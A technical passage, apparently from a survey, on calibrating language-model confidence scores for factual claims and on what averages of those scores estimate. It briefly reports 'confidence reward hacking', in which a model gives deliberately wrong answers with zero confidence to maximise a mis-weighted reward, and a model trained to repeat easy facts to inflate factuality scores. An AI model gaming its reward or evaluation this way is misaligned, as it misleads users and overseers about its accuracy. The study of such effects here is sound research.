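The average score barely reflects the change. It falls from 0.700 to 0.696, while the share of true claims falls by 20 points. If scores were calibrated before the change, the drop in their average, as a fraction of the drop in the share of true claims, equals the resolution divided by the uncertainty, here $0.0041/0.2100 \approx 0.02$. Scores that barely separate true claims from false ones therefore have nearly the same average whatever the share of true claims.

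If we know the new share, we can repair the correction by adding $\log 0.43 \approx -0.85$ to every corrected logit, which is the same as changing the intercept in Platt scaling. Usually we don't know the new share, and the claims have changed in other ways too.

### Harder and easier claims

A change in difficulty usually affects accuracy more than it affects confidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) measured this in a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They asked 11 models to state their confidence on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law-school admission test and at spotting made-up answers. On science trivia and reading comprehension, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

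Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built a test called LifeEval that lets them vary difficulty alone. A model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability.

| Allowed error | Average stated confidence | Actual probability |
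|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Between the easiest and hardest versions, the actual probability fell by 82 points, but confidence fell by only 46. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues favour the statistical explanation that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it varies less than accuracy does.

The effect was much weaker in the five reasoning models than in the six ordinary chat models. Michael and colleagues computed how much over-confidence rose with difficulty, on a scale where 1 means that confidence does not respond to difficulty. The reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the chat models 0.73, with Claude Haiku 3 at 0.996. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the effect may be smaller in current ones. However, LifeEval questions make their difficulty explicit, unlike ordinary factual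 questions.

These results concern stated percentages. In a side comparison on three of the models, token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidences and had a similar or slightly worse ECE.

A temperature fitted elsewhere could make both ends of LifeEval worse. The temperature of 2.4 from our example would raise the table's 34% average to 43% and lower its 80% average to 64%. Both changes are in the wrong direction because the models' confidences already vary too little.

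### Keeping only the highest scores

People often keep the claims with the highest scores and discard the rest. The highest scores are disproportionately ones that are too high. Suppose every claim in a batch has a 75% chance of being true, but random errors give a third of the claims a score of 0.65, a third 0.75 and a third 0.85. The average score is right, but the claims in the top third are scored 0.85 and are true only 75% of the time.

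A correction fitted at each score level would solve this problem by giving every claim 0.75. If scores are calibrated at every level and the new claims come from the same population, the claims kept by a threshold on the score alone will also be calibrated. But any correction is an estimate with random errors. Suppose histogram binning uses ten bins with 20 checked claims each, and 70% of all claims in every bin are true. By chance, the checked claims in some bins will include more true ones than in others, and the highest bin will get a corrected score of about 0.85 on average. A user who keeps only claims from that bin will expect about 15% of them to be false, when the real figure is 30%.

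A related problem is that the highest-scoring of several answers to one question may often have an inflated score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, sampled several answers per question from a model trained to state calibrated confidences. Keeping the most confident answer gave lower accuracy than a majority vote weighted by confidence. Inflated scores could explain this result, but agreement among the samples is also informative, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

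Selection matters for systems that filter their own output. The system in *Think Through Uncertainty* drops claims below a chosen confidence and prints the score beside each remaining claim. To test whether readers can trust these scores, someone would have to check a fresh sample of the claims that passed the filter.

### Trivia, false premises and doubtful labels

Abbasli and colleagues tested corrections on two very different kinds of question. They used 12,000 ordinary trivia questions from TriviaQA for fitting and 1,500 for testing. TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, many with false premises, which they split evenly between fitting and testing.

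In their claim-level method, GPT-4o-mini splits each response into claims of at most 15 words. Each claim's score is a weighted average of two signals: how often the claim recurs in other sampled responses, and a verification score. For the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, the verification score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For the others it is a verbal rating converted to a number, from 0 for "very low" to 1 for "very high". The method then applies temperature or Platt scaling to the claim scores. These are some of the resulting ECEs:

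| Model | TriviaQA, uncorrected | TriviaQA, temperature | TriviaQA, claim-level | TruthfulQA, uncorrected | TruthfulQA, temperature | TruthfulQA, claim-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.046 | 0.045 | 0.200 | 0.386 | 0.154 | 0.506 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.123 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.376 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.310 | 0.044 | 0.126 | 0.187 | 0.066 | 0.419 |
| GPT-4 | 0.101 | 0.105 | – | 0.325 | 0.230 | – |
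| GPT-4o | 0.090 | 0.096 | 0.006 | 0.277 | 0.118 | 0.412 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.067 | – | 0.087 | 0.325 | – | 0.066 |

The gains on TriviaQA are less general than the paper's summary suggests. The claim-level method beat the uncorrected scores only for Qwen and GPT-4o, and for Qwen, temperature scaling by itself did better. For GPT-4o, the claim-level method's ECE was about a fifteenth of temperature scaling's.

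On TruthfulQA, the method did worse than the uncorrected scores for four of the five models tested. Abbasli and colleagues highlight GPT-4o, for which the method had an ECE of 0.412, compared with 0.118 for temperature scaling. They conclude that GPT-4o confidently makes false claims when a question has a false premise, and that their method's scores reproduce this misplaced confidence.

The paper's own figures suggest the opposite. The paper also reports the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is computed by accepting claims from the highest score downwards, noting the share of accepted claims that are false at each step, and averaging these shares. The AURC is about equal to the overall share of false claims if the scores rank claims at random, and higher if they rank false claims above true ones. For GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, the claim-level scores ranked claims worse than chance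 (an AUROC of 0.370), but the AURC was only 0.002, so the labels must have marked at most about 0.2% of the claims false. With nearly every claim labelled true, an ECE of 0.412 means that the average score was about 0.59, which is far too low.

Such labels are hard to believe, because the AURC was just as tiny for Llama-3.1-8B (between 0.001 and 0.007 for every method), and a small model is very unlikely to be right more than 99% of the time on questions chosen to mislead. Abbasli and colleagues never explain how they decided which claims were true. The Platt scaling results are also odd. A successful Platt fit makes the average score match the share of true claims in the fitting half, so the scores should have been about right on the other half of the same dataset. But the ECE after Platt scaling was between 0.35 and 0.37 for four of the five models, so either the two halves had very different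 labels or the fit failed.

GPT-4o's score also came entirely from agreement among samples on TriviaQA, but entirely from the verbal rating on TruthfulQA. The difference between 0.006 and 0.412 would therefore be hard to interpret even with good labels.

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that misconceptions cause trouble. They computed P(True) for answers by four older open-weight models on six datasets. The average Brier score was 0.476 on TruthfulQA and between 0.261 and 0.377 on the others. Scoring every answer 0.5 would have given 0.25. A two-number correction fitted on TruthfulQA answers lowered the TruthfulQA average to 0.204, so the raw scores were badly wrong, but labels from the same kind of question could fix much of the error.

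### Calibration within many groups

*Multicalibration* requires scores to be calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap. If $g(x) = 1$ when claim $x$ belongs to group $g$, then

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid S = p,\; g(x) = 1) = p$$

for every group on a chosen list and every score $p$ that occurs in it. In the example at the start of this section, listing "easy" and "hard" as groups would force the scores to 0.90 and 0.60.

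Groups can overlap, since a single claim can be about mathematics, about a woman and about the nineteenth century, so we can't just fit a separate correction for each group. Instead, the basic algorithm rounds the scores to a grid, finds the combination of score and group with the largest squared error (weighted by size), and shifts the scores there by the average error. It repeats this until no large errors remain. Every shift lowers the Brier score on the fitting data, so the process must end.

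The groups have to be recognisable without knowing whether the claim is true. Detommaso and colleagues grouped questions automatically by similarity, or by a model's answers to yes-or-no questions such as whether the question concerned mathematics. The benefits over an ordinary correction were small. On MMLU, the average Brier score fell from 0.305 to 0.228 with the two-number correction and to 0.225 with their best multicalibration method. The basic algorithm reached only 0.252 because it overfitted. Most of the original error was apparently common to all groups, so one correction removed most of it.

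Some groups did benefit noticeably. For questions about security, the average squared calibration error was 0.149 before correction, 0.038 after the ordinary correction and 0.024 after multicalibration. Liu and Wu likewise found that using information about groups consistently improved calibration within groups of biographies without harming it overall.

A less demanding method gives each group its own intercept in Platt scaling. On the fitting data, this makes each group's average score equal its share of true claims, though individual score levels may still be off. That may be enough for someone who only wants average scores, and it needs less data than correcting every score level in every group. With ten score levels and 20 separate groups, 1,000 checked claims would average five per combination of level and group.

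Multicalibration protects only against changes in the proportions of the groups we specified. Detommaso and colleagues note that their guarantees hold for prompts like those in the fitting data, but not for adversarial ones. If the hard claims in our example become even harder, a score of 0.60 will be too high however carefully we fitted it.

### Refitting on a few local claims

When the new claims belong to no familiar group, we can check some of them and refit. For the hard claims scored 0.75, 20 randomly chosen and independent claims would give an estimate of the true share that is off by about 0.09 on average, compared with an error of 0.15 if we kept the old score. About seven checked claims are enough to break even. But if the old score were off by only 0.05, we would need about 60, and refitting on fewer would usually make the score worse. With so few labels it's best to keep the slope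 of the old correction and refit only the intercept. (A small checked sample can also correct an average directly, without correcting each score.)

Li and colleagues showed that even unlabelled local examples can help. They trained a small language model on 20,000 artificial mixtures of labelled subjects. Given 20 new questions without answers, it predicts how accurate the main model will be above each level of confidence, in effect by inferring the mixture of subjects. For PaLM2-Large on MMLU, this gave an ECE 16% lower than temperature scaling did. Li and colleagues also used the predictions to choose confidence thresholds meant to make 90% of accepted answers correct. The thresholds met this target for 85% of new mixtures, compared with 64% when they used one curve for all subjects, but they rejected somewhat more correct answers. The MMLU test used new mixtures of familiar subjects, so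 it doesn't show how the method would perform on a new subject.

### Training the model to be calibrated

Another approach is to change the model so that its confidence responds to difficulty in the first place. Damani and colleagues did this with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model states a confidence $q$ with each answer and receives 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between $q$ and that result. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

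$$p - \big[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The expected reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$, so it favours both the answer most likely to be right and an accurate confidence.

Weighting the squared penalty too heavily can reward deliberately wrong answers. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, studied the effect of multiplying the penalty by a number $k$. The best expected reward becomes $p - kp(1-p)$, which is negative when $p < 1 - 1/k$. With $k = 2$, a model that has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which earns 0. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and found that it can occur on practical datasets. RLCR avoids the incentive because its $k$ is 1.

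RLCR calibrated models much better on questions like those used for training than on other datasets. On HotpotQA, where models answer questions from several passages, its ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training that rewarded only right answers. Accuracy was almost the same (62% and 63%). On six other datasets, RLCR's average ECE was 0.21, seven times its error on HotpotQA, though still much lower than the 0.46 from rewarding only right answers and the original model's 0.40.

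*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Before this training, the three models examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses. Reinforcement learning can only reward or penalise confidences that the model produces, so it has little opportunity to teach low ones. Qwen3-8B still showed the hard-easy effect after RLCR: its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

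Wang and colleagues therefore added a stage before RLCR that trains the model on examples with confidences spread evenly over the whole range. This lowered the ECE after RLCR from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics, the subject of the training, and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects, where the average error was still about twice as large.

RLCR can also reduce accuracy if training continues too long. In an experiment in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), accuracy peaked after about 400 steps and then fell while the Brier score kept improving. On another dataset, a model output only confidences of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. A model with 4 billion parameters did not have this problem.

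All these methods train one confidence per answer. *Think Through Uncertainty* extends training to single claims in long responses. When the reward simply included a Brier term for each claim, about 95% of the confidences ended up above 0.9. Most claims became true as training progressed, and differences in the claims affected the reward more than differences in calibration did. Preference training worked better. For each response, the model was trained to prefer a version with the same claims but with confidences adjusted to match the fact-checks.

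For Llama-3.1-8B on FactBench, a collection of varied factual requests, the full method lowered the ECE from 0.162 to 0.136 and raised the AUROC from 0.541 to 0.667. On biographies, the share of true claims rose from 46% to 66%, but the ECE worsened from 0.124 to 0.189. The scores aren't fully comparable, because the original model's came from token probabilities and the trained model's are stated. Preference training itself doesn't seem to have caused the worse ECE on biographies. That ECE was 0.438 after the preparatory stages, which taught the model to list its claims with confidences, and preference training lowered it to 0.195.

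## What does an average of claim scores estimate?

People who want one number for a whole response usually average its claim scores. If the scores are calibrated, the average is an unbiased estimate of the share of claims that are true, even when the claims depend on one another.

### Expectations add, with or without dependence

Suppose a response has $n$ claims with scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$ and outcomes $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$. Write $\bar S$ for the average score and $\bar Y$ for the share of claims that are true. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, however the terms are related, so

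$$\mathbb{E}[\bar Y] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}[Y_i] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(Y_i = 1).$$

Calibration means that claims with a score of $p$ are true with probability $p$. Averaging over all the scores that claim $i$ might get gives $\Pr(Y_i=1) = \mathbb{E}[S_i]$, and therefore $\mathbb{E}[\bar Y] = \mathbb{E}[\bar S]$, whether or not the claims are independent.

Suppose two claims each have a calibrated score of 0.76. If they are independent, both are true with probability 0.578 and exactly one is true with probability 0.365, so the expected number of true claims is $2 \times 0.578 + 0.365 \approx 1.52$. If they are always both true or both false, both are true with probability 0.76, so the expected number is still $2 \times 0.76 = 1.52$.

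"Unbiased" describes the average over many responses. For the model from the first section that gets a biography either entirely right or entirely wrong, an average of 0.76 is correct over many biographies but far off in any single one. (How far a single response is likely to stray from its average is the subject of the next section.)

The result also depends on what we average over. Suppose half of all responses have 10 claims, of which 90% are true, half have 30 claims, of which 70% are true, and every claim gets a score of 0.75. In each pair of one short and one long response, 30 of the 40 claims are true, so the scores are calibrated over all claims. But the average response has 80% of its claims true, because short responses count as much as long ones. Averaging over responses therefore requires scores that are calibrated at each length.

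### A shared error does not average out

Let $c(s)$ be the share of claims with score $s$ that are true, which is the curve in a reliability diagram. Without calibration, the expected error of the average is

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar S - \bar Y] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[S_i - c(S_i)\big].$$

The error of the average is the average error of the scores, so it can't exceed the ECE (computed with a separate bin for each score).

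In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) derive the same identity for language models that grade responses. They point out that an average is unbiased as long as the errors average to zero, even if the scores are not fully calibrated. But errors that average to zero over one collection of claims may not do so over a collection with a different mix of scores. Suppose half of the claims score 0.90 and are true 80% of the time, and half score 0.60 and are true 70% of the time. The overall average is right, at 0.75, but the average for a response whose claims all score 0.90 is 10 points too high.

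Suppose the score of claim $i$ is $p_i + b + e_i$, where $p_i$ is the claim's probability of being true, $b$ is an error common to all the claims, and $e_i$ is an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The average score then differs from the average probability by $b$ plus the mean of the $e_i$. That mean has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ claims. If $\sigma = 0.10$, this is about 0.022 for 20 claims and 0.0007 for 20,000, while $b$ is the same for both.

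In the running example, every claim scores 0.95 and 76% are true, so $b = 0.19$. The table assumes independent claims, which is the best case for averaging.

| Claims | Error of the average | Standard deviation of the share true | False claims implied by the average | False claims expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.095 | 1 | 4.8 |
| 200 | 0.19 | 0.030 | 10 | 48 |
| 2,000 | 0.19 | 0.010 | 100 | 480 |
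| 20,000 | 0.19 | 0.003 | 1,000 | 4,800 |

With 20 claims, a gap of 0.19 between the average score and the share of claims that are true could be due to chance. With 20,000 claims, the same gap is more than 60 times the standard deviation. Adding claims reduces the random error in the average but not any systematic error in the scores.

Many causes of over-confidence produce shared errors of this kind. For example, presenting all of a response's claims to the model as its own answers tends to raise all their scores. A correction fitted on checked claims can remove most of a shared error. For the claims scored 0.95, the temperature fitted earlier leaves an error of 0.013.

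### Averaging classifier scores to estimate proportions

Social scientists faced this problem well before anyone scored chatbots' claims. They often use an imperfect classifier to estimate what share of a large collection of texts belongs to some category, a task called prevalence estimation or quantification. The simplest method, "classify and count", reports the share of texts that the classifier puts in the category. "Probabilistic classify and count" averages the classifier's probabilities instead.

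*The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations* (Card and Smith, 2018) tests whether calibration improves such averages. Card and Smith trained simple classifiers, based on words and short phrases, on either 500 or a few thousand labelled documents from one period, then estimated proportions in a later period. The four datasets were news articles labelled by how they framed an issue, Amazon reviews by whether readers found them helpful, Yelp reviews by city, and tweets by sentiment. One version of the averaging method used the classifier settings with the best classification performance, and the other used those with the lowest calibration error.

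Counting labels did worse, on average, than assuming the proportion had not changed since the earlier period. With only 500 labelled documents, averaging probabilities from the classifiers tuned for classification also did worse than this assumption on average. On the news articles and Amazon reviews, averages from the calibrated classifiers had the lowest mean error at both sample sizes. With 500 labelled news articles, they were significantly better than every alternative except Platt scaling, another way to calibrate before averaging. On the Yelp reviews and tweets, no method was significantly better than all the others.

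Card and Smith explain the difference by how the labels arise. Readers judge a review's helpfulness from its text, so the same text should get the same label in any collection. An author's city or mood, however, exists before the text and influences it, so the probability of the label given the text can change when the label becomes more common, and then the old calibration no longer holds. When Card and Smith made a large artificial change to the share of positive tweets, a method that adjusts counts for the classifier's error rates did much better than averaging.

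Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, ran simulations in which they knew the true share of positive labels. Each of the four datasets had 20,000 items with scores between 0 and 1. They drew up to 200 items from each tenth of the score range, looked up their labels, and used them to fit Platt scaling. They then averaged the corrected scores of all 20,000 items. In two datasets, each item's label was set first and determined the distribution of its score. In the other two, the score was set first and a fixed calibration curve gave the probability of a positive label. A "strong" classifier separates the classes better than a "weak" one.

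| Simulated dataset | True share | Average of calibrated scores | Average of raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label first, strong classifier | 20.0% | 20.4% | 39.7% |
| Label first, weak classifier | 20.0% | 19.7% | 35.4% |
| Score first, strong classifier | 23.1% | 24.1% | 39.4% |
| Score first, weak classifier | 31.2% | 31.3% | 39.5% |

Calibrated averages were within about one percentage point of the truth, and raw averages were 8 to 20 points too high. In both pairs, the raw average was further off for the strong classifier, so good discrimination did not help. But Wu and Resnick chose the score distributions, so the size of the raw errors doesn't indicate how far off a real classifier would be.

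They also applied the fitted corrections to new datasets. When the calibration curve stayed the same, the calibrated averages remained accurate (58.2% for a true share of 59.7%, and 33.3% for 33.4%). When the true share rose from 20% to 60% and the score distributions within each class stayed the same, the average was 52.6% with the strong classifier and 23.9% with the weak one. This is the failure described in the previous section, since the unbiasedness result requires scores calibrated on the new claims.

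Some companies rely on a stable calibration curve at large scale. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) describes a system that estimates how common certain content is in hundreds of simultaneous experiments. The system calibrates ranges of classifier scores once, against labels from a language model, and reuses the result for thousands of estimates a day. Any systematic error in the labels would carry over to every estimate.

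### Recent results with language models

Landesberg and Narayan tested averages of scores from a language-model judge. Five configurations of language models answered 4,961 user prompts, and GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, graded every answer for quality rather than factual accuracy. Grades from GPT-5 served as the truth, so the test measured agreement with a stronger model. For four of the configurations, calibration reduced the typical error of the average grade from 0.083 to 0.023. The 95% confidence intervals around the raw averages contained the true value in none of 50 runs. Intervals around the calibrated averages contained it about 95% of the time when they included a further correction and an allowance for uncertainty in the calibration. The fifth configuration gave deliberately unhelpful answers, and its average was still 0.31 too high after calibration.

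A low ECE doesn't guarantee a good estimate of something rare. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model, to detect 19 human values in sentences from news articles and party manifestos. On 14,569 test sentences, the raw probabilities had an ECE of only 0.012, yet their average implied 14% too many mentions of values. Each value appears in only about 3% of sentences, so a 14% excess is about 0.4 percentage points, which is consistent with the low ECE. After Platt scaling, the total was right.

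When false claims are rare, a small error in the average score can mean a large error in the estimated number of false claims. If 97% of claims are true and the average score is 0.98, the average is off by only 0.01, but it implies that 2% of claims are false instead of 3%, which is a third too few. Yes-or-no labels have the same problem. In an example from *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026), 0.1% of items break a rule and a language model wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, so about half of the flagged items break no rule.

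Yeste and Rosso also found that calibrated averages can understate differences between groups. A 10-point difference between manifestos and news appeared as 6.6 points on average, and a 10-point difference between source languages appeared as 3.7 points. They had fitted one correction to all the sentences, and the classifier missed some of what made the groups differ. Using a common correction to compare two chatbots could likewise score the more accurate one too low and the less accurate one too high.

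Replacing scores with yes-or-no verdicts does not remove a shared error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) analyses the common practice of reporting the share of answers that a language model judges correct. If a share $\theta$ of answers are correct, and the judge accepts a share $q_1$ of the correct ones and rejects a share $q_0$ of the incorrect ones, the expected share accepted is

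$$q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones will accept 60% of all answers when half are correct, and 84% when 90% are correct. Its acceptance rate is higher than the true share of correct answers in the first case and lower in the second. The two match only when 75% of the answers are correct. Scoring more answers would not correct these errors.

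In practice, counts based on model labels vary widely in accuracy. Yeste and Rosso prompted Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model, with labelled examples, and the resulting counts of mentions of values were 61% or 86% too high, depending on the set-up. When the model was fine-tuned on labelled sentences instead, the count was 54% too low. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model overestimated how often each of the four types of vulnerability appeared in 2,977 police incident logs.

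But counting can also work well. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026), Gemini 3.0 Flash inferred the religion of Indian voters from their names and regions. The resulting shares differed from published census figures by only 0.3 percentage points on average. Either the model made few errors or its errors cancelled, and no one could have confirmed that the count was right without the census figures. Raw token probabilities were less reliable in a related task, in which GPT-4o inferred the race of Florida voters. They were over-confident, with an ECE of 0.16.

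None of these studies averaged softmax scores for factual claims, so they don't show how large the error typically is for biographies. But the derivation above applies to any yes-or-no label.

### Repeated claims change the question

Suppose a response states one true claim seven times in different words and also makes three different false claims. Then 70% of the ten listed claims are true, but only 25% of the four distinct claims are. The average of calibrated scores over all ten is an unbiased estimate of the 70% figure, but most readers would probably want the 25% figure.

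Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Core* that a model can raise its average score by repeating easy facts. When they trained Mistral-7B to write biographies this way, the share of claims that passed a FActScore check rose from 54% to 78%. To prevent this, they filter the claims to keep a set in which none implies another, favouring less obvious claims. With this filter, the normal biographies scored 49.6% and the repetitive ones 21.9%.

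The effect is much smaller in ordinary text. *DnDScore* (2024) applied the same filter to claims that several methods had extracted from responses. Most FActScore results changed by less than two percent, and the largest drop was almost four percent.

The program that splits text into claims can also introduce repetition. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) give the example of a sentence saying that Ronaldo played for Corinthians and won two named cups there. Their program attached the club to each cup, producing four units from three facts. If the club were the only error, counting all four units would give a score of 50% true, while counting each fact once would give 67%. So repetition can lower a score as well as raise it. On ChatGPT biographies that people had checked by hand, counting repeated units only once brought the scores closer to the human ones.

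These are all choices of weights. For weights $w_i$ that sum to 1, the weighted average $\sum w_i S_i$ estimates the weighted share of true claims, $\sum w_i Y_i$. Giving each of the seven repeats a weight of 1/28 and each false fact a weight of 1/4 makes the four facts count equally. We could also give more weight to claims that matter more to the reader.

The weighted average remains unbiased if the scores are calibrated among the claims with each weight. Calibration over all claims together is not enough. For instance, if specific claims are true less often than vague ones with the same score, giving the specific claims extra weight makes the weighted average too high.

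### Which scale to average on

Suppose three claims have calibrated scores of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.50. There are at least three ways to average them:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of the probabilities | 0.83 |
| Geometric mean (average the logarithms, then convert back) | 0.79 |
| Mean of the logits, converted back to a probability | 0.96 |

The expected number of true claims is $0.99 + 0.99 + 0.50 = 2.48$, or 83% of three, so only the arithmetic mean of the probabilities estimates the share of claims that are true. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the scores, and that product is the probability that *all* the claims are true if they are independent. The geometric mean is lower than the arithmetic mean whenever the scores differ, and a single score of 0 makes it 0.

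Averaging logits gives too much influence to scores near 0 or 1. If the two high scores rise from 0.99 to 0.9999, the mean of the probabilities stays at 0.83, but the average logit, converted back to a probability, rises from 0.96 to 0.998, even though the third claim is still as likely to be false as true. Averaging logits can make sense for combining several forecasts of *one* event, but these are three different claims.

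Averaging over all the tokens in a response gives long claims more weight than short ones. If one claim has 30 tokens with a mean probability of 0.98 and another has 5 tokens with a mean of 0.60, the average over tokens is 0.93, but the average over the two claims is 0.79. Predictable tokens also inflate the average over tokens, as described earlier. In an example from *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &".

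We should also calibrate each claim's score before averaging, because the temperature was fitted to single claims, and an average of several different scores is not the score of any one claim. With a temperature of 2.4, raw scores of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.50 become 0.87, 0.87 and 0.50, which average 0.75. If we average the raw scores first, we get 0.83, which becomes 0.66 after we apply the temperature.

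## How much does an average of dependent claims tell us?

Over many responses, the average of calibrated scores matches the share of true claims, but a reader usually has only one response. The share of true claims in that response can be far from the average score, and the likely distance depends on how strongly the claims are correlated.

### The variance of an average

Suppose a response has $n$ claims, each true with probability $p$, and any two of them have correlation $\rho$. Each outcome has variance $p(1-p)$, and each pair of outcomes has covariance $\rho\,p(1-p)$. The variance of their sum consists of $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, since every pair counts twice. Dividing the sum by $n$ to get the share true, $\bar Y$, divides its variance by $n^2$:

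$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{n\,p(1-p) + n(n-1)\,\rho\,p(1-p)}{n^2} = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big].$$

When claims are uncorrelated, the bracket equals 1 and the formula reduces to the usual one for independent claims. Statisticians call the bracket the *design effect*. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys that interview several people from each neighbourhood. Neighbours tend to resemble one another, so the tenth interview on a street adds less information than the first.

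Dividing $n$ by the design effect gives the *effective number of claims*, the number of independent claims that would give an equally precise average:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

As $n$ grows, this number approaches $1/\rho$ and never exceeds it.

| Correlation ρ | Effective number, 20 claims | Effective number, 200 claims | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 200 | none |
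| 0.01 | 16.8 | 66.9 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply the same formula to repeated attempts at one problem. With a correlation of 0.1, they calculate that the tenth attempt adds about a quarter of an independent attempt and the hundredth adds less than a hundredth of one. They also show that the formula is exact for unequal correlations if every claim has the same probability of being true and $\rho$ is the mean correlation over all pairs.

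We can think of $\rho$ as a measure of how much responses differ. Suppose each response has its own underlying rate of true claims, $\theta$, and the claims are independent once we know $\theta$. Then

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{p(1-p)}.$$

For example, suppose a model writes about the right person in 80% of its biographies and mixes up namesakes in the other 20%. If 88% of the claims are true in the first group and 28% in the second, 76% are true overall. The variance of $\theta$ is $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.60^2 = 0.0576$, and dividing by $0.76 \times 0.24$ gives a correlation of 0.32.

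Correlations can also be negative. If a response contains both "born in 1980" and "born in 1990", at most one of the two is true, so the number of true claims varies less than it would if the claims were independent.

### The correlation left once the scores are known

The scores may already account for some of the correlation. Suppose 95% of claims in biographies of famous people are true, compared with 57% in biographies of obscure people. Errors within each biography are independent. Half of all biographies are of each kind, so 76% of claims are true overall.

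One program gives every claim a score of 0.76. Another gives 0.95 to claims about famous people and 0.57 to claims about obscure ones. Both are calibrated. Under the first program, a false claim means the person is probably obscure, which makes the other claims in the biography more doubtful. The correlation between claims is $0.19^2/0.1824 \approx 0.20$, so 20 claims from one biography carry about as much information as four independent claims. The reader can already tell from the second program's scores whether the person is famous or obscure, so a false claim is no further evidence about the others, and the remaining correlation is 0.

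The relevant $\rho$ is therefore the correlation that remains among the claims' outcomes once we know their scores. It belongs to the combination of claims and scores, so better scores can lower it even if the text stays the same. When the scores within a response differ, the general formula is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y \mid S) = \frac{1}{n^2}\Big[\sum_i s_i(1-s_i) + \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{Cov}(Y_i, Y_j \mid S)\Big],$$

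where $S$ stands for all the scores. This assumes that each $s_i$ is still the right probability when we know the other scores too, which is a stronger condition than ordinary calibration.

### Twenty claims worth three

In the running example, a biography has 20 claims with a raw score of 0.95. A reader who takes the score at face value and treats the claims as independent gets a standard error of

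$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{20}} \approx 0.05.$$

The range within two standard errors of 0.95 runs from 0.85 to above 1, so the reader would expect at least 17 of the 20 claims to be true.

But claims of this kind are true only 76% of the time. If their correlation is 0.3, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.76 \times 0.24}{20} \times (1 + 19 \times 0.3)} \approx 0.25,$$

and the 20 claims are worth $20/6.7 \approx 3$ independent ones.

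The reader's standard error is too small by a factor of five, partly because of over-confidence. Using 0.95 instead of 0.76 halves the standard error, because $p(1-p)$ shrinks as $p$ approaches 1. Ignoring the correlation makes it smaller by a further factor of 2.6. Over-confidence therefore makes the range too narrow as well as centring it too high.

To see how often each kind of response would occur, we need the whole distribution of $\theta$, not just its variance. A common choice is the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With that assumption, the four combinations are:

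| Assumption | Standard error | Chance that at least 17 are true | Chance that fewer than 10 are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.95, independent | 0.05 | 98% | almost 0% |
| p = 0.95, ρ = 0.3 | 0.13 | 90% | 2% |
| p = 0.76, independent | 0.10 | 26% | 0.3% |
| p = 0.76, ρ = 0.3 | 0.25 | 52% | 15% |

With $p = 0.76$, correlation makes very good biographies more common. All 20 claims are true in 23% of biographies, compared with 0.4% if the claims were independent. Biographies would often turn out better than a reader who relied on the average of 0.95 expected. But about one in seven has fewer than half of its claims right, which a reader who assumed independence would consider practically impossible.

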